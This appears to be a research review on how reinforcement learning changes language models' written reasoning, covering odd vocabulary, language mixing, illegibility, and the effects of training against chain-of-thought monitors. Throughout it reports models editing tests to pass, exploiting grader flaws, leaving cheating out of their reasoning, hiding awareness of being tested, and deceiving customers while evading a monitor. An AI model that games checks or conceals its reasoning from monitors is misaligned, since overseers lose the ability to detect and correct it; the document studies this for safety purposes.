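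Decoding also requires less than reasoning, because the model doesn't have to work out what the message should say. *All Code, No Thought* found that models could do much worse at mathematics when reasoning in a cipher that they could translate accurately, and that they reasoned better in ciphers that are more common in pretraining data. So a cipher's frequency may still affect how well models reason in it after it has almost stopped affecting how well they decode it.

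The difference grows with the length of the text. If a model gets each word right 98.4% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 4% chance of getting 200 words in a row right. It may still reach the right answer after some mistakes, but accuracy on single words is a poor guide to how well it handles a long chain of thought.

Nearly all of these tests used models already trained to follow instructions, and none counted how often a base model reasons in each code unprompted. Neither accuracy on request nor controllability (a model's ability to reshape its chain of thought when told to) can substitute for that count. The mixed languages and odd vocabulary that sometimes appear in models' reasoning are more relevant because they appear without being requested.

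## Changes in reasoning text that nobody trained for

Large RL runs offer a natural test of where odd language in a model's reasoning comes from. Developers mostly reward only the answers, and later find words and languages in the reasoning that nobody requested. If pretraining text determines what material RL can use, researchers should be able to trace these words and languages back to that text. They often can for individual words, but the meanings those words acquire are harder to trace.

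### Old words with new meanings

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed the reasoning model o3 through part of its RL training, before any safety training. They studied metagaming, which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one test, the model has to record measurements that exceed a permitted limit, and the researchers check whether it falsifies them. Wondering how a grading program will score the conversation counts as metagaming, but wondering whether a colleague will read the log does not, because the colleague is part of the story.

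Early in this stage, o3 rarely wrote "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of those uses referred to something outside the story, such as whoever or whatever was judging the model.

The researchers found these terms only through extensive manual review. o3 also overused words such as "disclaim" and "illusions", which stand out in a comparison of its word frequencies with those of ordinary web text. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* quotes an obviously strange fragment from an o3 transcript, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A sentence about a scoreboard is less obviously strange, because a reader could easily take the scoreboard for part of the story. The scoreboard wording is therefore a mild case of encoded reasoning, although o3 also wrote quite openly about reward and doesn't seem to have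 been hiding the subject.

Some of the increase probably comes from the model thinking more about graders and so using more words for them. The share of alignment-test responses in which o3 remarked that it was taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though this stage of training included no alignment tests. In the falsification test, metagaming became more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise.

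METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was being tested but wrongly named Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as the tester. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3 used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests they examined most closely, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". It also applied the name to earlier, possibly imaginary, tasks about subjects such as mine safety.

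Pretraining text could have supplied both the name "Redwood" and its association with tests of deceptive AI. The model then applied the name more broadly, much as some people call any vacuum cleaner a Hoover. OpenAI compared snapshots from different points in training, which showed that the shift in "watchers" and the other three words took place during RL. The counts for "Redwood" only compare test scenarios, so o3 may already have used the name loosely before RL. The RL tasks are another possible source of vocabulary, since they contain instructions and code. Nobody outside OpenAI can sample o3's base model to check these possibilities.

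### The history of "wait"

Researchers have traced the word "wait" much further. Reasoning models often write it before they reconsider a step, and some developers took the spread of such words during RL as a sign that RL had taught models to rethink. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word in models whose developers had released snapshots from several stages of training.

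OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its first stage of pretraining. After mid-training on text that included other models' written reasoning, it wrote the word 4 times per 1,000 tokens. RL then raised the rate from about 5 to about 12.

RL almost never introduced the word "wait" when the base model lacked it. Kou and colleagues examined 18 such runs, and in 17 of them "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on mathematics problems still rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points across all 18. By contrast, 13 of 14 models started using the word when developers trained them to imitate reasoning that contained it.

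The exception among the RL runs started from a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model that wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, it wrote the word more than 100 times as often. This would be expected if RL found a rare seed, since at that rate 100 million tokens of samples would contain about 230 instances. But several of the other base models also wrote the word occasionally, and it stayed rare after RL. These models improved without it, so the study doesn't show whether RL can introduce a word that a model needs to improve.

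RL can make a word that a model already uses more or less common, depending on how the developer runs the training. When Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO and no KL penalty, "wait" became slightly less common instead of more than doubling. They also taught a small Qwen model to open sentences with "Wait" by showing it 512 solved problems, which put the word in the seed set. The model then wrote it 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens, but after 400 steps of RL it didn't write it once in 3 million tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41% to 78%. A second experiment with a much higher length limit gave nearly the same result, so pressure to write shorter answers was not the cause.

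To test whether OLMo-3 used "wait" in response to errors, the team gave it partial solutions, some with an added arithmetic error, and checked whether the word appeared in the next two sentences. Before RL, it appeared after 47% of the solutions with an error and 20% of those without. After RL, it appeared after 74% and 25%. The word's connection with errors grew stronger, although false positives also rose and the researchers had predicted that the connection would disappear. RL therefore doesn't always change the meaning of the words it makes more common. "Wait" kept its ordinary meaning, which was useful for solving problems, while "scoreboard" came to refer to something that o3 had seldom discussed before.

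### Which languages appear

Models also switch languages in the middle of their reasoning. Wang, Lange and colleagues studied this in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), using DeepSeek-R1, several models distilled from it, and other reasoning models from Qwen and Google. They identified the language of each line and measured the mixture with entropy, which is zero when all the lines are in the same language and rises as they spread across more languages.

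The models mostly reasoned in the language of the logic puzzle when it was English or Chinese. When the puzzle was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, they often switched to English or Chinese, then usually returned to the puzzle's language for the final answer. Harder questions produced more mixing. For one distilled Llama model, the entropy of the language mix was 0.11 on elementary mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics.

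This broadly fits the pretraining mix, because models fall back on languages in which they have probably read the most. Switching languages also helped them. When Wang and colleagues restricted three of the distilled models to the Latin alphabet for reasoning about Hindi puzzles, accuracy rose by between 44% and 115%. Restricting them to the Hindi script gave the worst results. In one of these models, most of the layers also favoured Latin-script tokens when the puzzle was in Hindi, so the written switch matched a preference already present in the model's internal activity.

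The match is only approximate. On Arabic puzzles, the automatic detector also found lines of Persian in one model's reasoning, but it may have confused the two languages, which share most of their letters. More importantly, the developers don't publish the share of each language in their pretraining text, and Wang and colleagues did not trace the mixing to any stage of training. A proper test would be to pretrain models on different mixtures of languages, give them identical RL, and check whether the languages in their reasoning varied with the pretraining mixture.

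Their comparison of models before and after distillation suggests that distillation is another source. The original Llama model with 70 billion weights had an average entropy of 0.07 on the puzzles, but the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had 0.23. The distilled version had no RL of its own, so it probably picked up the tendency from R1's written reasoning.

### Reasoning that readers cannot follow

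*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared the readability of 14 models' reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Qwen's QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases, random words and fragments in other scripts, then gave a coherent answer. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more readable. Illegible text was more common on harder questions and, among models trained in the same way, more common in larger models.

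R1-Zero is the most informative of these models because DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model, without first training it on examples of readable reasoning. Its reasoning switched between English and Chinese. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text more readable but lowered performance. R1 is therefore weaker evidence of how reasoning text changes without such training, although it still mixes languages.

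The contrast with Claude doesn't isolate a cause either, because the models differ in their pretraining text, their later training and probably how much their developers shaped the reasoning. Developers have sometimes graded reasoning by accident, so even a run meant to leave it alone may have shaped it. If we treat every unreadable model as the natural result of RL and every readable one as proof of hidden pressure, no model could count as evidence against the theory.

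Comparisons between studies also need care because, as *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, researchers define legibility inconsistently. On some definitions, o3's "scoreboard" would count as legible. The paper also notes that reasoning may read smoothly but skip a step that only a stronger model can fill in.

### Compression, residue and inheritance

Strange text may be a useful form of compression that lets the model do more reasoning per token. DeepSeek's language reward lowered performance, which is some evidence for this. So is Jose's finding that cutting off the reasoning at a threshold of legibility reduced accuracy by 53%. But such a cut also removes any useful steps mixed in with the nonsense, so it doesn't show that the strange words themselves helped. And when a model switches from Hindi to English, the benefit may come from its greater practice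 in English rather than from saving tokens.

Language mixing doesn't consistently help. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a switch between Chinese and English could help, harm or make no difference. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) examined more than 80,000 pieces of reasoning and found that answers were more often correct when switching was accurate and more often wrong when it was frequent. Hard questions could cause both frequent switching and mistakes, so this doesn't prove that frequent switching caused the mistakes.

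Some of the text may instead be harmless residue, the kind of accidental habit 1a3orn describes. This would naturally explain a phrase like "disclaim disclaim". It explains "wait" less well, because OLMo-3 still wrote that word far more often after an error than after a correct step. Replacing the suspect words with neutral ones would test for residue and, unlike cutting off the reasoning, would leave the surrounding steps in place.

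The evidence for inheritance from earlier models is much stronger, at least for "wait" and probably for some language mixing. It supports the claim that text determines what a model samples, but it also suggests that a base model may already show the effects of another model's RL. A model can acquire a habit during RL and pass it on when its reasoning enters the next model's training text. The second model then has the habit before its own RL begins, and anyone who studied only that model would attribute the habit to the text. This may already be common. Kou and colleagues found that all four of the Qwen3.5 base models they tested wrote "wait" about once or twice per 1,000 tokens.

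An encoding could spread in the same way. A private meaning of "scoreboard" would rarely appear in ordinary writing, but a later model trained on o3's reasoning would get repeated examples of that meaning being used to solve problems. These would be more like the worked examples that seemed to help GPT-4 with ciphers than a definition in an article would be.

### Do separate runs drift in the same direction?

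If pretraining text determined which strange conventions appear, several RL runs from one base model should develop similar ones. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tested this with three small base models. They trained each model on grade-school word problems, five times with RL that rewarded only correct answers and five times by imitation of human solutions.

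To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller gave other models part of the reasoning without the question and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RL than after imitation. For Qwen there was almost no difference. Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, Llama about 8% and Gemma 3%. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when RL has to find new behaviour, but not when it only has to bring out what the model can already do. This is plausible but not well established, because the comparison covers only three models, which also differ in many other ways.

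They then had the models from repeated runs read one another's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models trained with RL understood each other less well than those trained by imitation, which suggests that each RL run had changed the reasoning in a different way. If encodings also vary like this between runs, the pretraining text could not determine which one appears. However, the models trained by imitation had all copied the same human solutions, so they would be expected to resemble one another. A fairer comparison would be between how well an RL model understands reasoning from its own run and from other runs of the same training.

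The same paper contains a proof that RL on outcomes permits unlimited drift. It defines the drift of a model $\pi$ from human language $P$ as

$$\text{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big],$$

the average KL divergence over prompts $x$. Since the reward depends only on the answer, the reasoning can move arbitrarily far from $P$ without losing reward. This is correct, but it establishes what RL allows rather than what it tends to do.

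The definition also includes changes that wouldn't trouble any reader. Suppose people explain a solution in two equally common ways, and a model uses one of them almost every time. As the probability that the model uses the other explanation approaches zero, the drift grows without limit, even though the model still writes plain English.

For the same reason, the paper's second result, that limiting drift limits reward, is less alarming than it sounds. A model that always gave the right answer would have infinite drift by this measure, however clearly it reasoned, because people sometimes give wrong answers. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that if a model's reasoning looked human and still led to right answers on problems too hard for people, the meaning of that reasoning would have changed. That is possible,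 but a model could also use ordinary words to reason better than people do.

### Legibility in late 2026

The latest large models have become harder to monitor, mostly for reasons other than strange vocabulary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in Astra's monitorability to shorter reasoning, which leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs and is sometimes empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on reasoning of similar length, the monitorability gap largely closed at longer lengths in three of the test environments but remained in two others. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, though Astra's ability to control its reasoning increased during RL.

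The wording also changed slightly. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by breaking a rule, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code modularisation, while Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI describes Astra's wording as mildly euphemistic and not necessarily deliberate. It is closer to using "tidy" for "rig" than to anything in o3's reasoning, and "modularisation" is a common programming term that any model that has read a lot of code would know.

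OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside ordinary, unrelated text. In a separate test, Astra and Sol had to hide confidential figures in a document. Astra usually encoded them in hexadecimal or base64, two standard ways of writing data, inside hidden comments, while Sol used acrostics, image metadata and captions. These methods are all well known, and the models could have read about them. The test shows which codes the models chose when they had to hide information, though in a finished document rather than in their reasoning.

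Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows a milder version of the same trend. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind considers the model harder to monitor than its predecessors but describes its reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Davies and Bearman also note that OpenAI, in a report on misbehaving agents, printed plain-language translations beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. They recommend that every developer score legibility on a common scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using an automated grader calibrated against human readers. Google already reports something close to this, but OpenAI and Anthropic use other measures, so the published figures cannot show whether Argon's reasoning is easier to read than Astra's.

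## What appears when training penalises the reasoning text

A model that is penalised when a monitor flags its reasoning may stop misbehaving, as intended. Or it may keep misbehaving but leave the incriminating thought out of its reasoning, replace the telltale words, or write the thought in a code that the monitor cannot read. If RL can reward only what a model samples, the first response to appear should be one that the model already samples often and that the monitor misses. In the experiments and accidents that researchers have described, this was usually omission. Rewording appeared in small experiments where the model needed to write something down. Developers have reported no new codes from the large runs discussed here.

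### Cheating that disappears from the reasoning

OpenAI's 2025 advice against strong pressure on the chain of thought came from an experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They trained a reasoning model to repair programs and rewarded it when all the tests passed. The model could cheat by editing the tests, which its instructions forbade. A second model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought for signs of cheating.

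At first the monitor had no effect on the reward. The model cheated more as training went on, and it wrote about its cheating so openly that by the halfway point the monitor caught nearly all of it. The researchers then trained another copy that earned its reward only if it also avoided triggering the monitor. This copy cheated less and wrote more genuine repairs, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical case the model discussed plausible fixes and which files to check, then changed a test so that it would always pass.

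This looks like omission, though a monitor's failure doesn't prove it. As Baker and colleagues point out, if a second monitor succeeds where the first fails, the information was in the text and the first monitor couldn't read it. If every monitor fails, the information may be missing or too well hidden. Omission is much more likely here, because changing one test takes so little planning that the model didn't need to encode anything.

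The monitor also saw only the reasoning, not the edits, so a model could evade it by leaving the cheating out of its reasoning. Baker and colleagues expect complicated cheating to be harder to carry out without writing about it. They suggest that with enough RL a model might learn a new language for planning such cheating, but they didn't observe one.

The timing of the pressure may matter too. In a separate comparison, the team gave each model up to 32 attempts to produce an answer the monitor accepted. Midway through training, the copy that had never faced pressure often used all 32 without success. If that happened half the time, the monitor accepted only about 2% of its attempts. So a developer who introduces a monitor late may start from a model that has almost stopped cheating silently, because training has made open cheating so common. For such a run, the base model's seed set is out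 of date, and the model's habits when the pressure begins matter instead.

Baker and colleagues also describe a weaker pressure that arises even if the monitor never affects the reward. OpenAI used the monitor to find flaws in its training tasks and then repaired them. In one large run, a monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of two widespread forms of cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the model's actions. If developers repair only the flaws that a monitor catches, the model can still earn reward by exploiting the others without mentioning it in its reasoning. Selective repair would therefore favour reasoning that omits the cheating, as an explicit penalty does, but the team had found no evidence of this effect.

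### Google's accidental penalty

According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google has since applied such pressure by mistake, in one training run that exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run as small and not part of any production model.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from a Google training run in which the reasoning was exposed to the penalty. During training, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, while the frequency of hacking-related terms fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning to the penalty, the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout, which suggests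 that the penalty caused the fall in the first run.

These figures fit the claim about sampling well. About one in nine hacks in the seed set was already silent, so RL had plenty of examples to reinforce and didn't need to find anything new.

Omission may not account for the whole change, however. As a rough calculation, suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the features associated with them. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would fall from about 89 to 80. That is a 10% drop, far short of the 61% drop in hacking terms. The model may also have written less about the hacks it still mentioned, described them in milder words, or spent less time considering hacks that it then rejected.

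Google now avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to the policy that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### Why a small effect could escape notice at OpenAI

OpenAI found a similar mistake in its own training. Some of the models that graded answers during RL could also read the chain of thought. OpenAI looked for damage and found none that it could clearly measure. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, largely agrees and says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

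OpenAI's main evidence was that giving the graders access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the scores they gave, and that the models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the mistake and got the same monitorability score.

Redwood explains how an important change could still have gone unnoticed. OpenAI judged how much seeing the reasoning affected the graders by comparing it with the effect of slightly rewording their instructions. If rewording changes 3% of the scores, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1%. In a very large training run, even a weak effect can act on a great many samples.

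The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood considers a hypothetical case in which the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those episodes and the grader penalised it only then. The penalty would affect 15 episodes in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Redwood guesses that the whole run might have contained ten trillion tokens, in which case the penalised episodes would still contain about 150 million tokens. The model could learn not to mention such wishes while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score might not change at all.

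OpenAI also ran experiments in which various amounts of pressure did not change several properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments applied pressure to more samples than the training of any released model had. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but thinks other properties may respond at different speeds. Redwood puts the chance that the accident suppressed signs of misaligned goals at about 3%.

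In this example, RL would need hardly any exploration to learn to omit the remark, since the model already leaves it out of 999 graded episodes in 1,000. The remark also doesn't help solve the task, so the model would gain nothing by encoding it. Finding no new code after an accident like this would therefore provide little reassurance.

### Anthropic's larger exposure

Anthropic exposed a larger share of its models' reasoning to the reward function, as its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an error gave the reward function access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end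 of training.

Mythos Preview leaves important thoughts out of its reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, the model suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Researchers detected the suspicion from the model's internal activity. Nobody has shown that the training error caused this omission.

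In a test where the model had to continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage, Mythos Preview's actions departed from its reasoning much more often than those of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. The error affected all three models, which suggests that it isn't the whole cause of the difference. Mythos Preview's greater ability may be another.

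Redwood suspects that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, and that these accidents are not the main reason. It proposes two other reasons. One is that Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its answers, so training on the answers can also change the reasoning. The other is that the examples developers use to prepare a model for RL may show models using reasoning they never wrote down. The second explanation is close to the joint proposal, because those examples would put omission in the seed set. But this text would be a small, selected collection used after pretraining.

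Redwood also argues that training against the chain of thought mostly changes how readily a model writes down its thoughts when it doesn't need to. It expects much less effect on the model's ability to do hard tasks without written reasoning. If so, accidents like these will mainly remove remarks that the model could have left out anyway.

### Silence produced by a KL penalty

A model can also learn to omit a thought when no monitor affects the reward. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK government's AI Security Institute noticed this while repeating an Anthropic experiment with open models, which they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They gave models programming problems that were mostly too hard for them. The software that ran the tests had three known flaws, any of which let a program pass without solving the problem. The researchers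 described the flaws in the prompt and told the model not to use them. The reward depended almost entirely on passing the tests, and a small part depended on putting the reasoning between the right tags.

The models learned to exploit the flaws anyway. The 32-billion-weight Olmo model planned its exploits openly when trained without a KL penalty. When trained with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.02, it wrote about solving the problem properly and then exploited a flaw.

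In UK AISI's June 2026 follow-up, three runs of the Olmo model from different random starting points showed the same pattern. In a single pair of runs with a Qwen model of the same size, the share of reasoning that didn't match the model's behaviour was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. Yet the penalty made up only 2–3% of the total training loss.

The researchers' preferred explanation starts from the fact that a KL penalty applies to every token, including those in the reasoning. It works like a small extra reward for each token $y_t$ of

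$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is everything that came before it. For example, suppose training has raised the probability of "exploit" at some point in the reasoning from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. With $\beta=0.02$, writing the word costs about 0.17. This is small beside the 4 points for passing the tests. But once the model can carry out the exploit without planning it in writing, the plan no longer earns anything, and even a small cost is enough to remove it. The reasoning then drifts back towards what the reference model would ordinarily write about a programming problem, which is an honest attempt to solve it.

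An invented example shows why the same model might hack openly without the penalty on its reasoning text. Suppose the reference model plans an exploit in 1 attempt in 1,000 and carries out half of those plans. In the other attempts, it reasons normally but still uses an exploit 1% of the time, so silent exploits are about 20 times as common as open ones. If honest attempts always fail, about 5% of successes contain a written plan, but only 0.05% of failures do. RL reinforces whatever is more common among successes than among failures, so written plans spread at first. Later, when nearly every attempt uses an exploit, a plan no longer improves the chance of success. Nothing then removes the plans unless there is a KL penalty, in which case the optimal policy returns to the original ratio of about 20 silent exploits to each open one.

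UK AISI also considered that Olmo might have memorised the three exploits, since they worked on every problem. But it could have memorised them equally well in the runs without the penalty, where it described them openly. Olmo might also have worked out the exploits internally, without using its written reasoning. This is hard to distinguish from memorisation, although the researchers would have expected it to carry over to other kinds of misbehaviour more than it did.

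Qwen's results point more directly to existing habits. UK AISI suspects that Qwen was mostly silent even without the penalty because its developer had trained it on correct reasoning about similar problems.

To test their explanation, the researchers applied the penalty only to the final code. This roughly halved the rate of silent hacking, which supports the idea that the penalty on the reasoning caused much of it. It is puzzling that the rate didn't fall further, because a program that exploits a flaw should be less surprising after a plan to exploit it, so a penalty on the code alone ought to favour open planning. Perhaps the penalty on the code also affected the reasoning, as training on final answers can.

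A small penalty for mismatched reasoning worked better. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the reasoning matched the behaviour, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward when it didn't. Nearly all the reasoning then disclosed the exploits. This was also monitor pressure, since the reward depended on what a monitor read, but it favoured disclosure. The effect of monitor pressure therefore depends on which reasoning is rewarded. UK AISI is unsure whether developers should use this method, because a model might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest.

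Models that described their exploits in their reasoning misbehaved about three times as often in separate tests as models that did not. The researchers suggest that a model that writes out its intention to cheat may absorb that intention more deeply, while one that doesn't may only have memorised a trick.

A model can exploit a flaw silently only if it can find the flaw without writing about it. UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on several collections of tasks with known flaws, and the models could almost always find the exploits with no written reasoning. It is harder to judge whether large developers would see the same effect. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, have used such penalties, but the leading American developers don't publish enough about their training to show whether they do. The three flaws were also easy to use and identical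 from problem to problem, and flaws in real tasks may not be.

For the joint proposal, the study provides good evidence that a model's earlier habits can determine what its reasoning looks like after RL. The evidence about pretraining text is weaker, because the reference models had already learned to follow instructions from selected examples. The habit also didn't depend on knowing about monitors. The model returned to ordinary reasoning about programming, which anyone would want it to learn.

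The study also complicates the case for KL penalties as a safeguard. A KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference model, which makes an unfamiliar code less likely to spread. But that closeness can also make the model more likely to leave the exploit out of its reasoning, since ordinary text seldom mentions it.

### When the model has to write something

UK AISI describes a framework from Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind that divides the reward into one part that depends on the output and another that depends on the reasoning text. The two parts conflict if text that scores well on the second cannot describe the computation needed to score well on the first. A model can resolve this conflict by leaving out that description only if it can do the computation without writing it down.

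According to thezvi, Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to do so, but its performance on hard tasks suffers. The test measured what the model could do on request rather than what RL teaches, but it suggests that hiding the reasoning hurts performance more when a task requires more of it.

Small studies have penalised words that a model can't easily do without. Researchers who tried to train a small model into encoded reasoning found that exploration was the limiting factor and that the model used near-synonyms first. Skaf and colleagues found that a model that had learned to replace some terms also replaced terms of the same class that it hadn't encountered during training.

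The exploration result supports the claim that RL reinforces only what the model samples, because training had trouble reaching an encoding that could have earned more reward. The early appearance of near-synonyms also fits the claim about pretraining text, since a model learns from ordinary writing which words can replace one another. But these substitutes barely count as encodings, because a person or a capable monitor would interpret them correctly at once.

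The result from Skaf and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the strictest version of the joint proposal. It suggests pretraining may supply a general ability to adopt conventions rather than any particular code. However, a model that extends a rule after training has rewarded many examples of it may still be unable to find the rule by itself.

### Is the easiest response simply the most common one?

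RL might just make the easiest change that increases reward. This simpler account could explain most of these results without giving pretraining text a special role. Baker and colleagues suggest something close to this when they note that the mix of good and bad behaviour left after training against a monitor depends partly on which is "easier to learn". Leaving out a sentence is easier than replacing its key words, which is easier than reasoning in a new code, so this account also predicts omission first, then near-synonyms, and codes last if at all.

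The two accounts agree so often partly because "easy" can mean different things. If the easiest response is the one the model is most likely to sample, the accounts are almost the same, and the joint proposal adds only that those probabilities come largely from text. But a response could also be easy because it reduces accuracy only slightly, or because it takes only a small change to the weights. In either case, a model might end up producing a response that is rare in its training text.

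Omission is therefore weak evidence for the joint proposal. Almost any body of text would teach a model to leave things unsaid, since writers never record every thought. A model trained on many ciphers and a model trained on none could both drop an unnecessary remark about cheating. To tell the accounts apart, researchers need responses that are equally easy but not equally common in text. For example, they could compare two substitute words that preserve the model's accuracy and get past the monitor equally well, but that the base model uses at very different rates. The joint proposal predicts that RL will usually settle on the more common word. If only ease matters, and ease doesn't depend on frequency, RL should be equally likely to settle on either word.

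Researchers could also change the model's habits before RL. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues proposed first training models to acknowledge when a hint in the prompt influences their answers, then running RL that rewards following misleading hints. The first step makes open acknowledgement more common when RL starts, without removing the incentive to exploit the hints. If the starting rate of acknowledgement affects what RL reinforces, a model trained this way first should exploit the hints more openly than one that wasn't.

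Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL. Researchers could apply it separately to omission, euphemism and code, after measuring how often each occurs before training. Google's figure of 11.2% for silent hacking is one such starting rate. Comparable rates for euphemisms and codes, along with how much accuracy the model loses by using each, would help show whether omission spreads because models already do it often or because it reduces accuracy so little.

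## Experiments that change the training text, and what they imply for publishing

If RL settles on the easiest way past a monitor, changing what a model has read should have little effect on which way it finds. Haskins and colleagues came closest to testing this by training models on extra documents about a monitor and comparing their reasoning with that of models that had read about something else. The documents made deception much harder to detect, even before any RL. But they described monitors rather than codes, so the experiment doesn't test whether reading about codes affects which ones RL finds.

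### Documents about a monitor

Haskins and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on machine-written documents. They first used it to train each model to hide known product defects from customers, then made two copies of the model. They trained the control copy on more documents about hiding defects. They trained the monitor-aware copy on documents about a monitor that searches the chain of thought for signs of such deception, and about the shutdown that follows if it finds any. The total number of documents was the same for both copies, and none contained an example of a chain of thought.

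All eight models deceived customers without being detected more often after reading about the monitor. In scenarios with a defect, the share of gpt-oss-120b's responses that were deceptive and undetected rose from 3.1% to 50.9%. gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight OpenAI model.

The monitor-aware copy differed from the control copy mostly in what it wrote while deceiving. The monitor missed about 68% of the monitor-aware copy's deceptions, compared with about 4% of the control copy's. The monitor-aware copy was not more deceptive overall. Across all scenarios, with or without a defect, it deceived in 37.7% of its responses, compared with 46.4% for the control copy.

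The monitor-aware copy's written reasoning still helped it deceive. With reasoning switched off, it deceived in 16.6% of responses, compared with the 25.7% in which it deceived undetected with reasoning on. This doesn't show that the text carried hidden information about the defect, since thinking in general terms about what to tell a customer might be enough to produce more denials.

That is largely what the model wrote. Haskins and colleagues used another model to judge whether each chain of thought could have come from a scenario with no defect. It ruled this out for 93.8% of the control copy's chains but only 38.4% of the monitor-aware copy's. The monitor-aware copy's chains often discussed what information to share without mentioning the defect, which is omission and does not resemble a cipher.

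The effect was smaller in a harder task, where the model had to build a complete command for stealing a credential. Detection fell by 7.4% on the turns where gpt-oss-120b carried out the theft, and by 22.5% on the other turns, where it did not need to mention the theft. In an online reply about the research, Haskins noted that making the answer depend more on the reasoning had not made concealment harder in variants of the defect task. Haskins expects the effect to vary between tasks. For example, a model proving a theorem can hardly leave out a lemma it needs.

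### What the models may have learned instead

Haskins and colleagues can't say how much of the concealment came from out-of-context reasoning about the monitor and how much from a simpler habit of avoiding concepts that the documents linked to detection. Either would keep the model from mentioning defects. The two would lead to different behavior in a new situation, where a model that reasons about the monitor should also hide things that the documents never mentioned.

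A reader of their online summary proposed a more innocent explanation. The test's instructions already told the model not to confirm internal information to outsiders, so if the model has come to believe that outsiders read its chain of thought, it may just be following that instruction there too. The reader suggested checking the model's internal activity to see whether the defect still affects the answer, or setting tasks that require information about the defect. A model that had stopped using the information should do worse on those tasks.

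In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the original documents. Their version of gpt-oss-120b denied the defect in 55.6% of the scenarios that had one, and the monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. They failed to reproduce the effect in two other models. Qwen3-32B learned to deceive but not to conceal its reasoning, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model didn't learn to deceive.

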